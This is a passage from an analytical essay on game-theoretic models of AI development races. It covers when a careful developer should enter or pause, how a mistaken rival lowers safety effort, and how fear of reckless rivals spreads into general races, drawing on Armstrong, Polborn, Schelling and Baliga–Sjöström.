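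In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pausing state can still win safely, while a racing state gains speed but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The answer therefore depends heavily on who is ahead. Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and measure the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. In a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these approximate thresholds for a state:

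- It pauses if its rival pauses when the cost is above 5.2*r* − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when the cost is above 19.7*r* − 1.

The next table applies them to two evenly matched states, and to a leader that would win 90% of the time against a laggard.

| | Cost above which it pauses if its rival pauses | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
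| Leader | any cost | 1.0 |
| Laggard | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "strategic worlds" by their stable outcomes. Both states race in Preemption, and both pause in Safe Harmony. Trust is a stag hunt, in which either of these outcomes can be stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. For the leader and laggard in the table, Subversion occurs when the cost is between 1.0 and 3.7.

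At a cost of 2, for example, the laggard has a 10% chance of winning if both states pause but a 33% chance if it races alone, so it takes the gamble. The leader still prefers to pause, because doing so gives it a 67% chance of finishing first with a safe AI and an expected payoff of 0.57, compared with 0.47 if it races too. Pausing also reduces the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5%.

On these figures, subversion appears only when the leader has a large enough lead to win about four times in five. When the lead is smaller, the laggard's sprint is a more serious threat, and the leader may want to race in response.

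The model assumes both states know the cost, but its thresholds also apply to a mistaken laggard. Suppose the cost is 9 and the laggard believes it is 2. The laggard races, but the careful leader should still pause, because pausing yields 0.22 and racing yields −0.59.

By contrast, a careful laggard facing a mistaken leader does slightly better by racing. At a cost of 9, racing yields −1.27 and pausing yields −1.29. Racing has this advantage because the model assigns a racing leader the same 15% risk whether or not anyone is racing against it. If the laggard's challenge raised that risk to 16%, the laggard would do better to pause. As in the entry condition, a developer with little chance of winning may do more harm by hurrying the leader than it could prevent.

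Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence favours restraint, because it makes extra speed less likely to decide the race. When Roussel and colleagues double their measure of this uncertainty, the thresholds for two equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30% instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9. None of this helps a leader that overrates its lead, since it may pause when its real lead is too small. The model ends when the first superintelligence appears, so it leaves out any later danger from the loser.

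### If we do not build it, someone worse will

Several AI companies have given a version of this argument as their reason for entering the field. In terms of the entry condition, the argument is that *a* is well below *b*, *b′* is close to *b*, and winning lets the developer prevent the worse outcome. If these premises are true, the argument can be very good. Suppose the careful developer has a 70% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and its entry raises the rival's risk only from 30% to 32%. Entering then yields −1.07, compared with −3.4 for staying out, and lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 30% to 17%.

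In 2024, Aschenbrenner made an influential case for racing. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and he thinks China could still win. A democratic country that held back might then be at the mercy of an authoritarian one, with no chance to recover. Anyone who accepts this will set *L* very low, and the first table shows how much a low *L* alone can justify.

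Someone who cares about safety could still reach his conclusion. As *Against racing to AGI* explains, supporters of racing can argue that researchers need advanced systems in order to learn how to control them, and that those systems could themselves do safety research. A slower country might then learn less about safety than it hoped. Supporters can also say that a lead gives the winner time to be careful. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps adds that a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives could be dangerous, because states might misjudge each other's progress. Faster development would shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war.

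A developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals is an estimate that may be wrong, and its founders probably would not have started the company without that belief. If the developer in the favourable example is wrong and its own risk is also 30%, entering is still better for it than staying out, yielding −2.5, but makes catastrophe slightly more likely overall. The developer would then be acting in its own interest while believing that it was protecting everyone else.

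Good intentions and better safety research may also achieve less during a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* points out that a test for dangerous behaviour is of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails it. The paper borrows a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which development is safe only while an AI's capability stays within the range that researchers know how to control. Even if researchers widen that range, a developer may have to stop if capability grows past it. If racing makes development twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it. This weakens the claim that racing is good for safety research, though it does not show that researchers could learn as much without advanced systems.

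The two philosophers add that controlling the AI would remove only some of the danger. A hostile takeover by AI is just one of the five possible catastrophes they list. People could also misuse an obedient AI, a rival could start a preventive war, repeated disruptions could bring down social institutions, or humans could gradually hand over power to machines. The remedies include laws, treaties and public debate, which take more time than a race allows. A developer that is better than its rival at controlling AI may therefore have a much smaller advantage in *a* than it thinks.

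**Entry reduces the danger only if it does not accelerate the rival much.** In the first table, an entrant with an even chance of winning and a 20% risk does not reduce the overall danger if the rival's risk rises from 30% to 40%. Entry may raise the rival's risk in this way even if the entrant means only to keep up, because the rival has to guess how fast the new project is moving. The entrant may also help the rival directly, since competitors can train their systems on the answers of a leading one. *Against racing to AGI* therefore treats the rival's decision to race as something a state can influence, whereas the usual argument takes it as fixed.

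In Katja Grace's analogy of a race across thin ice, someone who runs because Bob might run puts more weight on the ice and gives Bob a reason to run faster. Grace concluded that an individual's best choice could be to move slowly. Under the entry condition, moving slowly is better when the added weight matters more than the runner's greater care.

Winning the race helps only if the winner can use its lead to be careful or to stop the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a one-step lead would be enough, and suggest that dominance might require something more like fifteen steps. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because a state that stole the leader's model could catch up without repeating the work. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can withstand the best-equipped state attackers.

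Entering the race can be worse than staying out, even for a developer whose AI is perfectly safe. Suppose that a thief can finish its own AI after losing the race, that this AI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that the winner's AI can't prevent it. With the original payoffs and an even chance of winning, the safe developer could expect only −3.6 from entering, compared with −3.4 from staying out.

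Katzke and Futerman argue that a project loses its lead if rivals can steal its research, but that better security gives those rivals a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A state could avoid such an attack if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide its progress, but that is difficult when a project needs vast data centres, a great deal of energy and many researchers. Rivals might also hold off if they believed they had a good chance of winning, but the race would then be too close to leave any time for caution.

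Rendall and colleagues cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict. They expect a race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. The war game reflects what its players thought plausible, and nuclear-armed states have strong reasons not to attack each other. Still, if a state's fear is strong enough to justify racing, the state could also think it justifies a strike.

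A careful developer's hope for a decisive lead also conflicts with its claim to be safe. Katzke and Futerman think such a lead would probably require very sudden progress, because rivals could match or disrupt anything slower. But sudden progress would also make an AI hardest to control. A careful developer might be able to stay in control if development is slow, or win decisively if it is fast, but its case for racing requires it to do both in the same scenario.

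The danger to the political order at home that Katzke and Futerman warn about also affects the payoffs. A citizen who feared a coup by the few people in charge of a superintelligence would see a smaller gap between *W* and *L* than the project's leaders would.

These replies are more convincing against starting a race than against joining one with a rival that will never stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first adjust the usual payoff table for the added dangers by lowering each side's payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. A side that holds back while its rival races still gets 0, so racing remains the best response to a rival that races. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, and they concede that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race. Their main objection is that nobody should be certain of this. A careful developer might have good grounds for certainty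 about a mistaken rival, and it would then have to estimate the quantities in the entry condition. It could refuse to race for superintelligence without giving up other AI work, since, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a state can pursue a general lead in technology without such a race.

### Does it matter that someone else would do it?

A developer might admit that building advanced AI is wrong in itself and still argue that refusing would make no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal a villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The following week, to ease their consciences, the bandits each take just one bean from every plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that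 people should count their share of a harm even when it is too small to notice.

If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a developer that raises its probability by one percentage point causes 80 million deaths in expectation. An existing risk of 30% does not excuse that increase.

Each of Glover's bandits adds to the harm, but some people really are replaceable. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George can take a job in a weapons laboratory or leave it to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only consequences matter, he should probably take the job. Williams objected to treating George's deepest commitments as just one more item in a calculation. Many people believe they are more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to prevent, and they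 may refuse such a job even when refusing makes matters slightly worse.

An engineer who takes a job at an existing AI company may be in George's position, since the number of projects stays the same. A new company usually isn't, because it adds a project while the rival keeps building. With the original figures, the new company's entry reduces the danger to the public only if its own risk is below 20%, though it would profit from entering at any risk up to 36%. Between those two figures, the company can't justify entering by saying that "someone worse will build it," even if that is true of the rival.

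## How a mistaken rival lowers everyone's safety effort

Developers in a race must still decide how careful to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. If one developer wrongly thinks the risk is small, the others may cut their own precautions to keep up. Formal models differ on how much of the resulting danger comes from the mistake and how much from the others' response.

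### Safety as a handicap

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

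A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In equilibrium all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

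- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's safe win with its own, which is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. The gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The loss is ε/*n*.

The gain and the loss are equal when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, *s* is exactly 1 and no disaster occurs. If enmity rises to 1, *s* falls to 0.5 and a disaster has a 50% chance. If there are five teams instead of two, with *e* still at 0.5, *s* falls to 0.4. A team's recklessness causes harm only when it wins, and each of five teams wins less often, so each has less reason to be careful.

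The result also depends on what teams know about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks because they rarely win anyway and so have little to lose.

If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it must keep its safety level low enough to deter the runner-up from overtaking. If the leader has a capability lead of Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. It will not do so if it expects less from winning that way than from letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, again up to 1, so a smaller lead means less safety.

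The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to compare the chance of disaster in the three cases.

| Teams | μ | *e* | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can slightly reduce it when μ is large and capabilities are private, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could sometimes reduce the risk by keeping their capabilities secret, though they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They also recommend mergers and joint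 projects, which reduce both *n* and *e*.

### A team that sees no danger

All the teams in this model know how precautions affect the risk. The calculations below extend the model to a team that misjudges this effect. The first row of the table has two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities. If both teams judge the effect correctly, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is 0.

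Now suppose that one team believes its AI will be safe whatever it does. It thinks precautions would only slow it down, so it chooses *s* = 0, and if it wins a disaster is certain. The careful team's best reply follows in four steps:

1. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than *s*. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of this is (1 − *s*)²/2.
2. If it wins, its AI is safe with probability *s*. If it loses, there is a disaster, worth 0. Its expected payoff is therefore *s*(1 − *s*)²/2. Enmity drops out because the rival can never win safely.
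3. The slope of this payoff is (1 − *s*)(1 − 3*s*)/2, which is positive below *s* = 1/3 and negative above it. The best reply is *s* = 1/3.
4. At that level the careful team wins (2/3)²/2 = 2/9 of the time. The chance of disaster is 7/9 from the mistaken team plus 2/9 × 2/3 from the careful one, or 25/27, about 93%.

One team's mistake has raised the chance of disaster from 0 to 93%, and the careful team has cut its safety by two thirds. That cut made disaster less likely. If the careful team had kept *s* at 1, it would have needed a capability lead of more than 1 to win, which is impossible, so the mistaken team would always have won and disaster would have been certain.

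The careful team's response can do harm when the mistake is milder. Suppose the mistaken team recognises the danger but underestimates it, and each team correctly anticipates the other's safety level. If the mistaken team chooses level *t*, the careful team's best reply is (1 + 2*t*)/3. The last column shows what would happen if the careful team kept full safety and the mistaken team did not change its level.

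| Mistaken team's estimate of the danger, as a share of the truth | Its safety | Careful team's safety | Chance of disaster | Chance if the careful team kept *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 63% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 21% | 18% |
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| 34% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 68% | 73% |
| 27% or less | 0 | 0.33 | 93% | 100% |

When the mistaken team's safety is above about 0.48, the careful team makes a disaster more likely if it cuts its own safety. It still gains from the cut, because it wins more often and prefers its own success to its rival's. "We had to keep up" is therefore a better justification for a careful developer when its rival is extremely reckless than when its rival is only somewhat overconfident.

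These figures depend heavily on μ. Against a rival that takes no precautions, the careful team's best reply is a safety level of μ/3, so it keeps full safety once μ reaches 3. At μ = 4, it wins 28% of the time at full safety.

The example also assumes that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If the chance were only 30%, two accurate teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5 would already take no precautions, since they could gain speed at little risk. A mistaken rival would then not reduce safety any further. The mistake does the most harm when accurate teams would otherwise have been careful.

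### The least careful developer and the number of rivals

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every developer's technology is dangerous and that the overall risk depends only on the least restrained developer. Any developer more restrained than that one weakens its position in the contest without reducing the risk. In equilibrium, all developers therefore have the same level of restraint, which depends only on the developer that values winning most.

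In Polborn's model, all players know the risk, but a developer that overrates the prize would have the same effect as one that truly values it more. Suppose two developers each value winning at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. In one of Polborn's numerical examples, where greater strength gives a moderate advantage, the lowest equilibrium risk is about 7%. If one developer overrates the prize fourfold, that minimum rises to 20%. The careful developer relaxes its standards to match, but this adds no danger because its rival's standards already determine the risk. In another, worse equilibrium, neither developer shows any restraint, because neither can reduce the risk by being careful alone.

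Polborn finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors, at least when the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. The risk falls from 7% with two developers to between 4% and 5% with five. With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide the contest, but a developer that triggers a catastrophe loses just as much. This partly explains the disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams worry about their own recklessness only in the cases where they win. Both results assume that every developer judges the stakes accurately. A larger group is also more likely to include a developer that badly overrates the prize, and in Polborn's model that one developer determines everyone's safety effort.

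In a later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Polborn argues against having many firms. The paper models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous if it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hurt them anyway, as Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026).

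Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can increase both safety and speed. Above the critical number of firms, they increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm may benefit from credibly committing to move cautiously, because its competitors respond by slowing down. This works only if those competitors are at least partly aware of the risk, since a firm that saw no danger would have no reason to spend anything on safety.

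Safety can also suffer because a race leaves less time for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models safety knowledge as building up month by month, so a lab that advances quickly reaches each dangerous stage with less of it. In this model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they put into research would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

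Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the labs' eagerness to win so that the model reproduced the race. The results are illustrative, and competition plays a smaller role when the starting risk is lower. But they show how a careful lab could keep its safety budget unchanged and still become less safe by hurrying to match a mistaken rival.

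### When unsafe habits spread by imitation

Developers may copy whatever seems to work instead of calculating a best response. Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which successful strategies spread through such copying. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a race of *W* rounds. In each round a developer can play SAFE, which costs money and moves it one step forward, or UNSAFE, which is free and moves it *v* steps. The first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains, and one that plays UNSAFE half the time has half that risk.

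When the race is short, the prize matters much more than anything earned along the way. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize. Two unsafe ones earn *v* times as much per round, because they finish sooner, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Safety needs a higher risk than this in order to spread. Consider a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize if the rival is safe and nothing otherwise. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, multiplied by *v*(1 − *p*). Safety does better only when

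*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, everyone would be better off if all played SAFE, but UNSAFE tends to take over. In simulations, 81% of the population ended up always playing UNSAFE when *p* was 75%, but almost none did when it was 90%. Han and colleagues find that the gap between the thresholds widens with more competitors, because each race is more likely to include at least one reckless developer.

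Han and colleagues also test a conditional strategy, in which a developer plays SAFE first and then copies its rival's last move. This does not help in a short race, because a single safe round puts the developer behind. In a long race, where intermediate profits matter more than the final prize, conditional players help keep development safe even when unsafe work is hard to detect. The researchers therefore warn that announcing the imminent arrival of AGI could speed up the race and reduce safety. If so, a developer's mistake about when AGI will arrive could cause much the same harm as a mistake about its danger.

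These simulations let every developer compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, place the players on networks instead. The results barely change on a regular grid, where each player has four neighbours. In short races, unsafe play becomes much rarer on networks where a few hubs have very many links. Hubs play more contests, so they can accumulate larger payoffs, and others imitate them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's payoff by its number of links, the drop in unsafe play largely disappears.

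When some of the best-connected players are made to commit to SAFE permanently, unsafe play elsewhere falls sharply in short races. In long races, converting only the best-connected player, one player out of a thousand, is usually enough to make the whole population safe. But converting these players also suppresses risk-taking when it would benefit the population.

The study supports working on the most influential developers first, but its simulations differ from frontier AI in two ways. They have a hundred to a thousand or so players, while frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers. A disaster in the game also harms only the developers who took the risk, but a real catastrophe would hit the safe ones too. If other developers copy a successful hub, they would presumably copy a mistaken one too, at least until something went wrong.

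People seem to respond to a rival's recklessness in roughly this way. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, 338 participants played companies in a game much like the one above. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5, and the player who got furthest won 100 points. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of ending it.

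Two players who always chose the safe option could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose the unsafe option could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. Participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%.

The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of what a player did next. A player who had just played safe and was level in the race had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just done so.

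This pattern would fit a careful developer cutting its precautions to keep up, but Fernández Domingos and Han found it in exploratory analyses and do not claim that one move caused the next. They also told all players the true risk, so the experiment did not include a mistaken player. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which AI language models played the game, reports that the models used more extreme strategies than people did. That may matter if companies ever delegate such decisions to AI, but it is weak evidence about how their managers behave now.

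### Safety that does not slow a developer down

In most of these models, a developer must give up speed or money to be safer. Commercial developers also have reasons to be careful other than fear of catastrophe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantage can cause a race to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments. A careful developer might then benefit from letting a mistaken one go first, provided any accident is small enough for both to survive.

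Some safety work also makes a product better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay for safer behaviour. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The company that supplies the underlying AI may still invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

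Even a developer that saw no danger would do safety work that its customers paid for. In the extension above, suppose that this work provides the first 0.25 of safety without slowing anyone down. The mistaken team's safety then rises from 0 to 0.25, the careful team's best reply rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the chance of disaster falls from 93% to 68%. A legal minimum at the same level would have the same effect. How much commercial incentives help depends on whether the work that prevents everyday errors also prevents catastrophes. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and a developer could eliminate these from a chatbot but still be unable to control the underlying system.

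## How a small chance of a reckless rival spreads into a general race

Two developers can end up racing even if neither is mistaken. Suppose A and B both put the risk of catastrophe at 12%, with the payoffs of the simple game (*W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *d* = 9). Each would hold if it were sure the other would. But A cannot see B's estimate, and thinks there is a 10% chance that B is mistaken and will build regardless. That doubt is too small by itself to make A build. However, B may have the same doubt about A, so A must also allow for the chance that B will build out of fear. B can reason the same way, and each may end up building only because it expects the other to.

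Thomas Schelling, an American economist, analysed this kind of fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself could grow as each side considered what the other feared. He noted that business partners who could each run off with the firm's money have the same problem.

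### How much doubt a developer can tolerate

Let *x* be the chance that the rival builds. In the simple game, holding yields 0 if the rival holds and −1 − 8*p* if it builds, while building yields 1 − 10*p* or −9*p*. Averaging over what the rival might do, holding is at least as good as building when

−*x*(1 + 8*p*) ≥ (1 − *x*)(1 − 10*p*) − 9*px*,

which simplifies to

*x* ≤ (10*p* − 1)/(9*p*).

The right side is the developer's tolerable doubt, the highest chance of a rival building at which it will still hold.

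| Developer's estimate of the risk | Tolerable doubt |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 10.5% | 5% |
| 12% | 19% |
| 15% | 37% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 50% | 89% |

At 12%, A can tolerate its original doubt of 10%, but not another 9 points on top.

Schelling's first model produced a sharp threshold instead of the gradual escalation he was looking for. In it, both sides know exactly how likely the other is to attack irrationally. If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, neither side chooses to attack as long as both chances are below 50%. If either chance is higher, both attack. Similarly, suppose A and B know that they both put the risk at 12%, and that each has a 15% chance of building by mistake. Both can hold off, because each knows the other has no reason to build out of fear. If either had a 20% chance of building by mistake, both would build.

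The escalation returned when Schelling considered people who shoot out of nervousness or governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that fears an attack may act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives its rival more to fear. These worries were current when he wrote. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) recounts how the Soviet foreign minister described American and Soviet bombers meeting over the Arctic after a false alarm, each side mistaking the other's planes for a real attack. A developer that treats a rival's hiring or chip purchases as signs of a secret project could make the same kind of error.

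### How fear spreads through private estimates

Fear can also spread without nervousness or false alarms if developers do not know each other's estimates. The following figures are an illustration. Two developers each know their own estimate of the risk and the range from which their rival's estimate comes, with every value in the range equally likely. Rearranging the formula for tolerable doubt, a developer that expects its rival to build with probability *x* will build if its own estimate is below

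1/(10 − 9*x*).

Suppose first that estimates range from 9.9% to 11.9%. The 5% of developers whose estimates are below 10% will build regardless of what their rival does. The others must therefore expect at least a 5% chance that their rival will build, which raises the cut-off from 10% to about 10.5%. At that cut-off, 29% of developers build. Once the others take this into account, the cut-off rises to 13.5%, above every estimate in the range, and everybody builds.

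The outcome is very different if estimates range from 8% to 48%, although 5% of developers still build regardless.

| Share of developers that build | Estimates from 9.9% to 11.9% | Estimates from 8% to 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the rival | 5% | 5% |
| After one round of fear | 29% | 6.2% |
| After two rounds | 100% | 6.5% |
| In the end | 100% | 6.6% |

The outcomes differ because the narrow group has more developers with estimates just above the cut-off. Near 10%, each extra percentage point of doubt raises the cut-off by about 0.09 points. In the narrow group, 4.5% of developers fall within that 0.09-point band, so each point of doubt creates another 4.5 points. In the wide group only about 0.2% do, and each round of doubt adds less than a quarter as much as the round before. Economists would recognise this as a multiplier, which can level off or keep growing. Schelling used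 the same word, and Wilson traces Schelling's mathematics to the Keynesian models of national income on which he had trained. If 5% of developers build regardless and estimates are evenly spread, the range must be at least about 14.5 points wide for the doubt to stop spreading.

Clustered risk estimates do no harm if they are well above the threshold. Suppose 5% of developers are mistaken and the rest all put the risk near 30%. The careful developers can tolerate a 74% chance that their rival builds, so a 5% chance does not change their decision. Fear can spread only through a chain of developers with intermediate estimates, each only slightly more cautious than the last.

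The wide group could still end up in a general race, because everyone building is also an equilibrium there. The fear dies out if developers start by expecting few rivals to build, but if they start by expecting more than about 85% to build, they all end up building.

Nobody knows which group real developers resemble. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI put the probability of doom at 10% or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". These statements do not show how close each developer is to its threshold, which also depends on how it values the prize and the loss.

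### The theorem of Baliga and Sjöström

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a general result about when a small fear that a rival will arm leads everyone to arm. Two countries decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. If neither does, both get 0. A country that arms pays a cost *c*, which only it knows, and gains *m* if its rival stays unarmed. A country that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses *D*, which is larger than any possible cost. Costs are independent draws from the same known distribution, which starts at zero.

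A country with a cost below *m* always arms. Any other country prefers to stay unarmed if its rival does, so two such countries are in a stag hunt. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a country's cost is no higher than *c*. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" is that

*F*(*c*)*D* ≥ *c* for every possible *c*.

If the condition holds, an arms race is certain for any *m* above zero, however small. If it fails and *m* is small enough, there is also an equilibrium with some chance of restraint.

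When *m* is tiny, tolerable doubt in this game is approximately *c*/*D*, and the condition requires at least 10% of countries to have a tolerable doubt of 10% or less, at least half to have one of 50% or less, and so on. At every step, enough countries have then already decided to arm that the next ones arm out of fear.

Suppose *D* is 10, costs are evenly spread between 0 and 8, and *m* is 0.08. Only 1% of countries would arm whatever the others did. Fear of them raises the share to 2.2%, then to 3.8%, and after fourteen rounds every country arms. The rounds are steps in each country's reasoning, so all of this can happen before anyone has built a weapon.

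Baliga and Sjöström emphasise that wide uncertainty causes the race, whereas in the AI example the wide group was safer. The results differ because an even spread of costs gives an even spread of tolerable doubts, from almost nothing to 80%, while an even spread of risk estimates does not. Tolerable doubt rises steeply once a developer's risk estimate passes the threshold, so half of all developers in the wide AI group can tolerate a doubt of more than 71%. That leaves too few easily frightened developers to keep the fear spreading.

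The theorem does not apply directly to the AI game because it assumes that a country's private cost matters equally whether or not its rival arms. In the AI game, a developer's estimate of *p* matters much more when the rival holds. But the round-by-round reasoning works in both games.

**Making one side's preferences public can stop the race from spreading.** Suppose B belongs to the narrow AI group and A knows for certain that B's estimate is 11%. B can tolerate a 10% chance that A will build, and there is only a 5% chance that A's estimate is low enough to make it build regardless. B can therefore hold back, and so can A unless its estimate is that low. About 71% of developers in the narrow group have estimates high enough to reassure a rival in this way, if they can prove them.

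A developer may also gain by limiting its own ability to surprise others. Schelling compared this to two wary partners who put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

### Whether talk can restore trust

Every country wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim that it is peaceful, which would seem to make an unsupported promise useless. Baliga and Sjöström show that even if aggressive countries honestly call themselves hawks and the others call themselves doves, an arms race is certain when the multiplier condition holds.

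They find a stranger pattern that works. The table applies it to the numerical example above.

| Country's cost of arming | Share of countries | What it says | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 14% | Dove | Arms |
| Somewhat higher | 6% | Hawk | Stays unarmed only if its rival also says hawk |
| Highest | 80% | Dove | Stays unarmed only if its rival also says dove |

The most aggressive countries pose as doves because they want to arm while their rival does not. Somewhat less aggressive countries care most about matching their rival. They say "hawk", which may provoke more arming but lets them learn exactly what the rival will do. The most peaceful countries avoid saying "hawk" because it would draw them into more arms races. When two countries have both said "dove", each knows that the other is not in the middle group. This stops fear from spreading, and the peaceful countries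 can take the risk of trusting each other.

In this example, talk reduces the chance that both countries arm from 100% to about 13%. Both stay unarmed 65% of the time, and one arms against an unarmed rival 22% of the time. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of arming approaches zero as countries that always arm become rarer. In the example, though, the chance that both stay unarmed reaches 95% only when one country in 10,000 would always arm, rather than one in 100. AI developers are unlikely to be that reliable if their estimates vary as much as in the examples of the unilateralist's curse.

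The countries must also coordinate on this particular use of words. If they ignore all messages, the arms race remains certain, and in another equilibrium with meaningful talk, they avoid it only about half the time. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) is more pessimistic. In its model, even minor misperceptions can prevent states from cooperating, and in many situations talking beforehand does not help.

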